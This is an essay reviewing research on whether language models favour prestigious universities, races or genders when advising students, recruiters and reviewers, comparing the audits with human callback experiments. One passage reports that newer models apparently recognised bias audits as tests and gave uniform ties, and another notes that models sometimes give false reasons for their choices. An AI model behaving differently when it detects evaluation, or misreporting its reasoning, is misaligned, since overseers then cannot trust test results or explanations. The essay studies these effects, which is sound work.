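In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They wrote 360 profiles of students applying for a master's degree, one for every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. Each student asked for three universities offering "a good chance of acceptance". The researchers sent each request to each model ten times.

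Depending on the model, 52 to 80 percent of the recommended universities were in the United States or the United Kingdom. These countries have only about 19 percent of the universities in the QS world ranking, which the researchers used as their list. Llama named 481 different universities, while Gemma named only 96.

Prestige is only one possible reason for this concentration. The students wrote in English and might want to study in English. The models' training data also probably contained much more text about American and British universities than about others, so a model that suggested the universities mentioned most often in that data would produce a similar list.

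The effect of wealth relates more directly to prestige. Shailya and colleagues gave each recommended university a reputation score, from 1 for the top of the QS ranking to 0 for any university that was unranked or ranked 1,200th or lower.

| Average reputation score | High wealth | Moderate wealth | Low wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
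| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

All three models recommended more prestigious universities to wealthier students, and the difference was largest for Mistral. If every university it suggested had been ranked, its scores would correspond to average ranks of about 44 for wealthy students and 513 for poor ones. But the poor students' score could also mean that Mistral suggested universities as prestigious as the wealthy students' three-fifths of the time and unranked ones otherwise. That would be quite different advice, but the average score would be the same.

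### Preferring prestige or answering the question

Shailya and colleagues describe the effect of wealth as "digital gatekeeping", because poor students may never hear about prestigious universities that offer scholarships. This is a reasonable concern, but the prompt gave the models a reason to treat wealthy and poor students differently. It was a question about where the student was likely to be accepted, and it included the student's finances but no grades. Finances affect whether a student can afford to go, so a model could reasonably infer that the student wanted them taken into account.

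A model following the prompt might therefore suggest cheaper universities to a poor student even if it has no general preference for prestige. It might also infer the missing grades from the student's wealth, which would be a worse reason because a poor student with excellent grades would get needlessly cautious advice.

The advice to wealthy students is harder to explain as following instructions. When the prompt described students only by their wealth, Mistral most often suggested Stanford to wealthy students, and Llama and Gemma most often suggested Oxford. Neither university is likely to accept a student about whom we know only that they are wealthy. Even for poor students, Llama most often suggested Edinburgh, which is also highly ranked. The models seem to have favored famous universities even when the prompt asked for ones likely to accept the student.

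But the models recommended less prestigious universities when the student in another version of the prompt asked for "regionally accessible" ones. The average reputation score fell from 0.85 to 0.54 for Llama, from 0.74 to 0.50 for Mistral and from 0.59 to 0.30 for Gemma. This suggests that the models recommend prestigious universities partly by default, and that a user can weaken this tendency by asking for something else.

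The size of that fall is doubtful, however. With the regional request, all three models scored exactly zero for Germany on Shailya and colleagues' measure of how well a model covered a country's universities, although some of the students were German. It would be strange if the models never suggested a German university to a German who wanted to stay nearby. The researchers may have failed to match some universities to their names in the QS list. Any unmatched university would have counted as unranked, which would lower the reputation scores as well.

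A researcher could test whether the models used wealth as a substitute for grades by adding the grades and seeing whether the effect of wealth shrank. Shailya and colleagues tested a prompt in which the student had a strong academic record, but they don't report reputation scores by wealth for it. The best evidence comes from *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, to act as an experienced counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about a student. One question was about what the student should do after school, with options ranging from starting work to attending a good university.

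Wealth had a large effect when a label such as "low-income" was the only description of the student. On a scale from 1 to 4, answers about college and future prospects were 0.42 points lower for low-income students than for a student with no label, and 0.47 points higher for affluent students. Across the counselling topics that the researchers could combine, labels for wealth or class moved the answers by an average of 0.31 points. When the description included average grades and attendance, the effect fell to 0.08 points.

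This supports the idea that models use wealth to fill in missing information about ability. A student who gives their grades may therefore get advice that depends less on their family's income. But Adamczyk and colleagues named no universities, and their models answered as a counsellor instead of advising the student directly, so the result may not apply to a student who asks a chatbot whether to choose Harvard.

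The models also differed considerably. The 14 labels also covered race, gender and immigrant background, and GPT-5.2 treated students with 13 of them much like a student with no label. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gap between poor and affluent students. Results from the three small models that Shailya and colleagues tested are therefore weak evidence of what a leading chatbot would tell a student today.

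## How well do the human experiments predict what models do?

The employer experiments correctly predict that models favor the most famous universities. It is unclear whether they also predict the size of that preference, and nobody has properly tested whether changed conditions affect it the same way in models as in employers.

Employers and models both seem to favor a few very famous universities and treat most others much alike, so the callback experiments do get this less obvious pattern roughly right. But anyone who guessed that models respond to fame would have predicted it without the experiments. The method would be better tested on a trait for which the human evidence is strong and the answer is harder to guess.

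### Race as a check on the method

Race is a good test case because researchers have studied it in many callback experiments. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2023) combined callback experiments from 2005 to 2020 and found that Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, while women received 4 percent more than men. If these results predict what models do, models should strongly favor White candidates and slightly favor women.

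Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, chosen to resemble those of Fortune 500 companies. For each posting, they made four pairs of profiles, using distinctively Black and White names from earlier callback experiments. The table shows the percentage-point gaps in phone-screen rates for seven of the fourteen models they tested.

| Model | Released | Callback rate in the race audit | White minus Black | Men minus women |
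|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

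Only GPT-3.5 favored White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names by a statistically significant margin (seven after correcting for the number of tests), and four showed no clear gap. The human experiments therefore predict the wrong direction for current models.

GPT-3.5 favored men, which employers on average do not, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women. So GPT-3.5 matched employers on race but not on gender, most later models did the reverse, and no model in the audit matched them on both.

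The comparison between old and new models includes only one old model, GPT-3.5, so the difference may reflect that model more than 2023 models in general. There is stronger evidence that recent models don't share employers' preference for White applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found a racial gap in shortlisting of only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

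Those five models may have behaved differently because they recognized the test. When they ranked four applications that were identical except for names signaling different races, the result was always a tie. They usually answered, when asked in a separate session what the request was for, that it was a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. A model shown the same résumé from Harvard and from Bridgewater State might also recognize a test, and a tie would then be weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

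### The answer depends on what the auditor asks for

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and all 22 showed a significant preference for women. When the same models scored each CV separately, women's scores were only 0.09 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are), and no model showed a significant difference.

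Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models what each candidate would earn. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. The versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and these accounted for much of the gap. When the descriptive words were the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

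Both this audit and the one by Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini. The model was more likely to offer women a phone screen, but its salary estimates were on average $899 higher for men. So an experiment that correctly predicts whom a model will select may still be a poor guide to the salary it will suggest.

### Did post-training change race but not universities?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training reversed the racial gap. Under this explanation, models first learn employers' preferences from text, and developers then train away the ones they consider discriminatory. A preference for Harvard might remain because few developers consider it discriminatory.

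Researchers can test the first half of this account by comparing a post-trained model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this for ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications, whose résumés stated their race, gender and whether they had a disability. Post-training made the advantages for Black candidates and for women each about five times as large.

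But post-training also made the models respond about four and a half times as strongly to years of education and about three and a half times as strongly to grades. The effect of race changed little relative to the effect of education. Being Black was worth about 0.9 years of education in the base models and 1.0 years after post-training. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training seems mainly to have made them respond more to everything on the résumé.

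Wang and colleagues' base models also slightly favored Black candidates. If models first learned employers' preference for White applicants, the base models should have shown it.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used names to signal race instead of stating it, and found a much smaller change in ten other pairs of models. Post-training raised the callback rate by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for Black candidates and for women. The shift for race came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had penalized Black candidates by about 7 points.

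The most consistent change Bone and colleagues found was against older applicants, whose callback rate fell by 3.6 points. American law prohibits age discrimination too, so post-training doesn't simply remove the preferences that the law forbids. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that it does. It found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, raised its measure of expertise in models' answers but left the order of demographic groups mostly unchanged.

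There are still reasons to expect universities to be different from race and gender. Wang and colleagues found that about 5 percent of the safety examples used to post-train one model, Olmo 3, mentioned race and 6 percent mentioned gender. Developers have less incentive to write such examples about universities. Training that makes a model pay more attention to qualifications might also strengthen its response to a famous university.

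Some results fit this expectation. The four models that scored MIT above Guayaquil showed no significant effect of the candidate's personal name. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, citing Iso and colleagues, suggest that training has reduced demographic bias but not educational bias. However, neither audit compared models before and after post-training. Wang and colleagues did, but their résumés listed a degree subject and dates without a university, and Bone and colleagues didn't test university names either. Nobody seems to have shown that post-training changes responses to race but not to universities.

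### Turning a score gap into a selection rate

To compare the size of the name effect in employers and models, we have to convert one measure into the other. A callback ratio compares the shares of two groups that pass a threshold, while a score gap is the difference between the groups' scores. How much a score gap changes those shares depends on how widely the scores vary and where the threshold is.

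Even a 0.3-point gap on a 10-point scale can raise the selection rate by more than half. Suppose ordinary graduates' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a recruiter interviews everyone above a cut-off that 10 percent of them clear. That cut-off is 1.28 points above their average. If an elite name adds 0.3 points, the cut-off is only 0.98 points above the average for elite graduates, and about 16 percent of them clear it.

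The same 0.3 points has different effects at other cut-offs.

| Ordinary graduates selected | Elite graduates selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 16.3% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94.3% | 1.05 |

We can also work in reverse and convert callback rates into gaps in apparent quality, if we assume that employers call everyone whose apparent quality exceeds a cut-off. The callback rates of 10 and 6.4 percent in Gaddis's experiment correspond to a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. Mihut's rates correspond to a gap of only 0.04. For race, GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.21 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

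On this scale, the models' preference for MIT could be about as large as employers' preference for Harvard, Stanford and Duke. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.3-point gap would be 0.3 standard deviations, slightly larger than Gaddis's 0.24. If they had a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap would be 0.15 and would raise a 10 percent selection rate to only about 13 percent. The comparison should use the standard deviation of scores among the applicants a recruiter is actually choosing between, which an audit of nearly identical candidates can't measure.

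The conversion also assumes that a model would select the candidates it scores highest, but Rozado's results cast doubt on this. If the models had scored two CVs separately and picked the higher score, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would have led them to choose the woman about 52.5 percent of the time, but they chose her 56.9 percent of the time. Asking models to choose seems to produce a larger preference than their scores imply, and the same may be true for universities.

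### A Yale expert in the courtroom

One small study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), directly compares the effect of a university's name in models with a human benchmark, though not in hiring. Models were given a criminal case in which an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testified that the defendant was mentally fit to stand trial. They then rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

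All four models that gave usable answers gave lower ratings with the Yale expert, by 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 0.4 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.6 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking. Liu reports a corresponding difference of 1.5 points in people, so the models' average difference of 0.35 points is about a quarter of the human effect.

That comparison is weak evidence that universities influence models less than they influence people. Liu used one case and ten runs per condition, and individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9. If ratings within a model had a standard deviation of 1.5, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 between two averages of ten. A lower rating also may not mean the Yale expert was more persuasive, because testimony that a defendant is fit for trial should, if anything, make a severe sentence more likely.

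The human benchmark of 1.5 points comes from *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), an experiment in which mock jurors watched a civil trial about whether chemicals had made someone ill. No one in that trial could be sentenced to death, so the jurors can't have been answering the question Liu asked the models.

Liu's other results also suggest that human and model responses to prestige have no fixed ratio. In a discrimination case, Gemini awarded employees three times as much when the defendant was a prestigious company, which matches Liu's human benchmark. Yet Gemini responded least to the expert's university.

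### When nobody is being ranked

A score gap affects who is selected only if it moves someone across a cut-off or past another candidate. Suppose a recruiter asks whether an applicant meets a job's requirements, and the model passes anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant who would score 7.5 with a Bridgewater State degree and 7.8 with a Harvard degree passes either way. With the same 0.3-point gap, the Harvard name changes the decision only for applicants who would score between 5.7 and 6 with the Bridgewater State degree. A pass-or-fail audit can therefore miss a name effect that would matter to a recruiter who sorts applicants by score.

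Most users who ask a model for personal advice aren't competing for a place on its shortlist. If a chatbot rates a graduate's CV 7.8 instead of 7.5, the difference has little effect. Differences in salary advice matter more because the graduate can act on the figure directly. If the chatbot recommends an opening request that is $7,000 higher, the graduate can ask for that much more whether or not anyone else applied.

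### Do models respond to changed conditions as employers do?

The employer experiments provide few predictions to test here. Mihut's comparison of strong and weak résumés was inconclusive, and Gaddis's clearest finding about when an elite degree helps is that Black graduates of elite universities did only as well as White graduates of less selective ones. A model that didn't favor White candidates wouldn't reproduce that pattern, even if it favored Harvard graduates as much as employers do.

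When both candidates had published in *Nature*, models scored the one from MIT only slightly above the one from Guayaquil. This loosely resembles how employers are more tolerant of for-profit colleges when a job requires a license. But both results have other possible explanations, and a license is very different from a *Nature* paper.

Race allows a better comparison, and here the model results don't match the human ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger résumé helped White applicants more than Black ones. In Wang and colleagues' post-trained models, general skills counted for about 60 percent more for Black candidates than for otherwise similar White ones, although grades counted about equally for both.

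Models also differ in how they respond to changed conditions. Karvonen and Marks found that racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) similarly tested whether weaker candidates, a relaxed prompt and language about cultural fit would provoke bias in three newer models, but the gaps by race and gender stayed very small.

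Failures of this kind are common when models stand in for people. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects from published media experiments, but only 27 percent of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with human participants, so the low second figure isn't entirely due to the models. Still, a condition that weakens the name effect in employers may not weaken it in a model.

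### Advice to recruiters and advice to graduates

For selector advice, the human experiments correctly predict the direction of the effect when the university is as famous as Harvard or MIT. It is unclear whether they predict its size. The effects could be similar after conversion, but the studies compared different universities, and the conversion depends on a spread of scores that nobody has measured in a real pool of applicants. Nobody has tested whether the experiments predict how the effect of universities responds to changed conditions, and the results for race are discouraging.

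For personal advice about salary, the direction matches too, at least in the 2024 versions of ChatGPT. The callback experiments may have little to do with this match, since they measure whether an employer replies, not what the employer would pay. For gender, callbacks and salary advice go in opposite directions. Employers reply slightly more often to women, but Born and colleagues found that recent models recommend higher salaries to men. Nobody has tested the other two standards. Sizes could be compared by expressing the Harvard premium in years of experience, but that requires graduates whose experience differs, and Geiger and colleagues gave every graduate the same two years of internships.

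Callback experiments make no definite prediction about the advice models give on where to study. A model could recommend Harvard for its teaching or advise against it because of the cost, and neither answer would show whether the model shares employers' preferences about graduates.

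## What does a model associate with a university's name?

An employer who favors Harvard graduates usually believes something about them, for example that they learn quickly. Models have similar associations, some of which are wrong. When researchers asked a model to invent professors, it gave those at Harvard and Stanford far more publications than those at less prestigious universities, which is probably realistic. It also gave them tenure (a permanent post) far more often, which seems to be the opposite of what happens in reality. Nobody has shown that such associations cause the effects of university names on models' advice.

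### Identical papers, different universities

The invented professors come from *Prestige over merit*, in which Howell and colleagues also measured how a university's name affects a model's judgments. They asked GPT-4o-mini to assess ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. They removed the real authors' names and attributed the papers to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus. The model judged each combination of paper, author and university 50 times, producing 80,000 answers to each of five questions.

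As a reviewer, the model recommended rejecting 6.9 percent of papers from the two less prestigious universities and 6.4 percent of papers from Harvard and Stanford. This half-point gap is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of prestige as "the dominant cue", because the gap between White authors (6.8 percent) and Hispanic authors (6.2 percent) was at least as large. The description does fit the quality scores, which varied more with the university than with the author's gender or race. According to the abstract, most effects on rejection are "fragile to correction" for the number of tests.

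Even the effects on quality scores were small. As an editor, the model gave papers from the more prestigious universities an average of 82.5 out of 100, compared with 81.7 for the others. As a reviewer, it gave averages of 72.4 and 72.0. These gaps are 0.08 and 0.05 standard deviations, well below the 0.24 implied by the callback rates in Gaddis's experiment.

The half-point difference also depends on very few papers. Naming a less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 1.6 points for the three biology papers and made no difference for the other seven. The editor rejected 10 percent of submissions whichever university the prompt named, as it would if it always rejected the same one of the ten papers. *PNAS* had already published all ten, so few were likely to be borderline, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for unpublished work.

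An audit with weaker papers supports that expectation. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had rejected half of them. One model, QwQ 32B, moved 21.4 percent of the rejected papers into the accepted range when the author came from a highly ranked university, and 17.5 percent when the author came from a lower-ranked one. That 3.9-point gap is about eight times the earlier half-point figure. But the lower-ranked universities included Gondar in Ethiopia and Lagos in Nigeria, so the country may explain some of the gap.

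The abstract of *Prestige over merit* also reports a larger effect. Rejections fell by about a quarter when the prompt named any author. The model rejected 8.2 percent of anonymous papers and a smaller share of even the papers from Bridgewater State and Stanislaus, so prestige doesn't explain the fall. The anonymous rate comes from only 500 reviews, and a simple comparison can't rule out chance.

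### Invented professors

To find out what might explain the scores, Howell and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write CVs for the same invented authors. They requested five CVs for each combination of author, university and field, or 8,000 in total.

The invented professors at Harvard and Stanford averaged 39 publications, compared with 15 for those at Bridgewater State and Stanislaus. They also had nearly four times as many citations and published in more frequently cited journals. Real professors probably differ in the same direction, because research universities like Harvard and Stanford hire people largely to do research, while many professors at the other two spend more of their time teaching.

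The result for tenure is harder to defend. The odds that an invented professor had tenure were about 26 times as high at the two elite universities as at the other two. Together with the other averages in the study, this implies that roughly half of the invented professors at the elite universities had tenure, compared with a few percent at the others.

Official American statistics show the opposite pattern. In 2021–22, 36.5 percent of full-time faculty at private nonprofit universities that award doctorates had tenure, according to the National Center for Education Statistics table *Percentage of degree-granting postsecondary institutions with a tenure system* (2022). The figure was 54.5 percent at public universities that award master's degrees but few doctorates, the closest category for Bridgewater State.

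These figures include lecturers and researchers, who rarely have tenure, whereas the model could choose only among three ranks of professor. But the gap remains within those ranks. For example, 60.8 percent of associate professors had tenure at the private doctoral universities, compared with 90.2 percent at the public master's universities. NCES groups Harvard and Stanford with many less famous universities, so the table can't show exactly how wrong the model was about those two.

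A model that linked famous universities with success in general would predict tenure more often for people at Harvard, because tenure is a mark of individual success. This would be a mistake, since Harvard doesn't grant tenure more freely. An employer who made the same mistake would hold a false belief about a group.

However, the prompt labelled each university's prestige as well as naming it. It told the model to choose a plausible university for the professor's doctorate, "consistent with the field and prestige level", and later asked for citation figures that took prestige into account. The CVs may therefore show what the model associates with the word "prestige" rather than with Harvard. They also can't directly explain the reviews, because a different model wrote those.

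### Invented technology workers

In an earlier study, *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet invent 432 employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft, from software engineers to vice presidents, and choose where each had studied. They report that Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared 72.45 percent of the time, compared with 8.56 percent for real employees on LinkedIn. All three models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

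Ranjan and Gupta's overall figure of 72.45 percent is the number of times an elite university appeared (313) divided by the number of invented employees (432). It isn't the share of employees who attended one, because a single employee could have a bachelor's degree from Berkeley, a master's from Stanford and a doctorate from MIT. For GPT-3.5, the same measure reached 116.67 percent, with 168 mentions for 144 employees. If every elite graduate in that group had three such degrees, only 56 employees, or 39 percent, would have attended an elite university.

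The LinkedIn figure isn't a fair benchmark either, because the invented employees were divided equally between junior, middle and senior jobs, while most real employees are in junior ones. On LinkedIn, the elite universities' rate was 6.96 percent for junior jobs, 16.58 percent for middle ones and 22.87 percent for senior ones. Weighting the three levels equally gives about 15.5 percent. GPT-3.5 and Claude still named elite universities at several times that rate, but Gemini's rate of 27.78 percent was less than twice as high.

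Even a corrected comparison wouldn't show that the models had false beliefs about technology workers. Suppose 3 percent of Google's engineers went to Stanford and no more than 2 percent went to any other university. A model asked to describe one typical engineer could reasonably choose Stanford every time, so 100 percent of the engineers it described would have gone there. It would be better to ask the model what percentage of Google's engineers went to Stanford and compare its estimate with the real figure.

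Using invented people as substitutes for real ones can still be misleading. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each person's profile. With one type of profile, a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election predicted that the Democrats would win everywhere. The paper's sample profile describes a data analyst in Manhattan with a Columbia degree and an income of $185,000.

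### Four possible origins

If a university's name affects a model's advice, the effect could come from facts about graduates, general praise for famous universities, imitation of human advisers, or post-training. More than one of these could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions.

If the model has learned facts about graduates from text, the effect should be roughly accurate and depend on the job. An MIT degree should help an engineer more than a pastry chef. The effect should also shrink when the prompt includes the information the name stands in for, such as the candidate's test results.

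General praise would have a broader effect. People write admiringly about Harvard in novels, news stories and advertisements, and a model trained on this text might associate Harvard's name with almost anything good. The model would then favor Harvard even where a degree is irrelevant, and make errors that flatter Harvard, such as the one about tenure. The effect would depend on how famous and admired a name is, so even a fictional school like Hogwarts could benefit.

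A model could also imitate human advisers, because its training text includes advice from recruiters, career counselors and reviewers. It might reproduce what they typically recommend without drawing on any association between universities and ability. Of the four origins, this one gives the strongest reason to expect models to match the callback experiments in detail, including the reluctance of low-paying employers to pursue graduates of selective universities. If models imitate advisers, the effect should also change with the role the prompt assigns. A model told to recruit for an investment bank should give more weight to the university than one told to hire programmers for a start-up.

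The first three origins should all have a detectable effect in the base model, before post-training. If post-training rewards a preference for elite universities, the effect should appear or grow at that stage, and it should differ between models built on the same base but trained on different ratings.

The evidence on where models' associations with universities come from is mixed. The tenure error suggests that they come from general praise, but GPT-4o also told hiring managers to offer less to graduates of some fraudulent universities, which suggests that it had learned facts about them. The reviews in the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues are also mixed. One model wrote that an affiliation with Lagos suggested "potential resource constraints", a factual claim, while another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". Some reviews were more lenient toward authors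 from less-known universities, as a kind human reviewer might be. These comments are only weak evidence of what changed the ratings, because models sometimes give false reasons for their choices.

### Where models get their taste in brands

No published experiment seems to separate these origins for universities, but one on commercial brands comes close. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the models' most common pick differed from the brand they named most often. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and for search, they most often named Google but picked DuckDuckGo.

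Parikh then traced these picks through the training of three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The base models already answered differently when a prompt was worded as advice. One of them completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Imitating human writing would produce this difference, since people who recommend browsers presumably mention Firefox more often than people who list well-known ones.

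Post-training then strengthened the preference, but only during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the answer marked as better in each pair. DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand, relative to the best-known one, by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. The earlier stage, training on sample answers, hardly changed the models' picks from a fixed list.

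In about 260,000 pairs used to train one of the models, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice recommended the brand that models now pick. The preference may have come indirectly from the models that judged the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu's picks toward the brands GPT-4o favors by 8 points (90 percent interval 2 to 14).

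Post-training could therefore change how a model treats universities even if the training examples never mention one. DPO mostly moved the models away from the best-known brand and toward specialist brands, so it might make a model mention Harvard less when a student asks where to study physics. A recruiter's request is different because the model is recommending a candidate, and the university is only one fact about that person.

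Another experiment also found that training on sample answers has limited influence. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models and trained each on the sample answers originally used for the other. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same answers. But they didn't test DPO, the stage that mattered most for brands, or measure responses to universities.

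### Looking beneath the answer

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training hides models' preference for prestigious universities without removing it. They compared the rating each model gave with the average of all the ratings it might have given, weighted by their probabilities. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the highly ranked university a better rating in 4.3 percent of comparisons and a worse one in 1.5 percent, with ties in the rest. With the weighted averages, those figures rose to 68.6 and 26.6 percent.

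Rounding could produce the same pattern. If the weighted averages are 6.12 and 6.10, the model will probably answer 6 for both, so a slight preference disappears even though nothing has trained the model to hide it. The percentages also count a gap of 0.02 points the same as a gap of 2 points, so they show how common the preference is, not how strong. To show that post-training hides the preference, the researchers would have needed to test the base models too.

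Fuentes and Mueller, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a pattern in models' internal activity that distinguishes statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", from statements by beginners. Strengthening this pattern in one small model raised the share of IT candidates it would hire from 50 to 75 percent, and weakening the pattern lowered the share to 25 percent. In two of the three models they tested, the pattern was stronger for users who said they were college graduates than for those who said they had never attended.

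This pattern is the closest thing yet found in a model to an employer's belief that graduates are competent, because it responds to education and affects hiring. Fuentes and Mueller didn't vary the university, but their method could show whether naming Harvard strengthens the pattern more than naming Bridgewater State does. If so, researchers could check whether naming Harvard also strengthens patterns for unrelated virtues such as kindness, as it would if the name worked as general praise.

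Failing to find an association this way wouldn't prove it was absent. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activity along a direction linked to race altered its credit decisions. Yet the researchers found no feature that corresponded to race when they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into separate features. They suggest that the information was spread across many features. A model could store a university's prestige in the same way.

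## Can signalling or statistical discrimination explain a model's advice?

Statistical discrimination could explain some of a model's preference for elite graduates. It requires only a rule that fills gaps in a candidate's record with a group average, and a model can learn such a rule from text. Signalling explains less. It may be why Harvard's name is informative, but it requires applicants who respond to employers, and there are none when a model answers a prompt. Neither theory easily explains the Hogwarts result. No audit so far can show how much of the effect comes from group averages and how much from general admiration for famous names.

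### The payoff belongs to the user

Unlike an employer, who loses money on a bad hire, a model loses nothing by recommending one. Post-training rewards the answers that raters or other models preferred, which isn't the same as rewarding good hires. If signalling and statistical discrimination require whoever makes the judgment to gain or lose from it, neither theory applies to a model.

But the recruiter has a payoff. A recruiter who uses a printed table of average test scores by university to choose whom to interview is practicing statistical discrimination, even though the table itself has no payoff. The same could be true of a recruiter who uses a model, provided that the model's advice serves the recruiter's interests.

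An auditor could test this explanation by varying how much harm a bad hire would do. Suppose a model estimates two graduates' skill at 65 and 60. A recruiter for whom a bad hire would be a serious problem might interview only people above 62, while one who can easily dismiss a poor worker might interview everyone above 55. The model's estimates should be the same for both recruiters, but its advice should differ. Nobody seems to have tried this with universities.

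Models don't always choose people by how well they would perform. In the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues on sharing an article, a dataset or a CV, the large models' preference for people from the Global South mostly followed national income, and was weak or absent when both people's countries were equally rich. This looks like a judgment about need, which isn't part of an employer's payoff. Need is more relevant to sharing an article than to hiring, but a recruiter can't assume that a model told to select people will consider only performance.

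Personal advice is meant to benefit the graduate, who needs to know how the employer will respond. The graduate doesn't need an estimate of their own skill, because they have better evidence of it than the employer does. Statistical discrimination can therefore affect good salary advice only indirectly, when the advice takes into account that employers practise it.

### Do models weigh evidence correctly?

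A prompt leaves out most of what an employer would learn about a candidate in an interview, so there is a lot of uncertainty that a group average could reduce. It is less clear whether a model's answers change correctly when the prompt includes more information. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which determines how much a probability should change given new evidence. The formula that combines a test score with a group average applies this rule.

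*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. In one task, the researchers told a model how common each of eight invented types of protein was and what measurements each type tended to produce. The model then saw some measurements and gave a probability for each type. None of the five models came close to the correct probabilities when it had to answer immediately. The newer ones often picked the right type but were too confident or not confident enough. When these newer models could write out intermediate steps before answering, their probabilities were almost exactly right.

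Prompts don't state the probability that a Harvard graduate can manage a project, so the model has to supply it. The evidence that models follow Bayes' rule is weaker for less artificial tasks. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged court cases as evidence arrived. Large models' stated beliefs were only moderately correlated with what the rule implied, and the errors persisted when the prompt told the models to follow it. These errors may shrink as models improve, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models followed the rule more closely.

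In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) directly tested models' use of group averages. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule required.

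This was an easy test, however, because in at least 99 percent of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero. Anyone who has performed surgery must then be the doctor, whatever their gender. Employers rarely get such conclusive evidence, so the result doesn't show how a model would weigh a university's average against an ordinary reference or test score.

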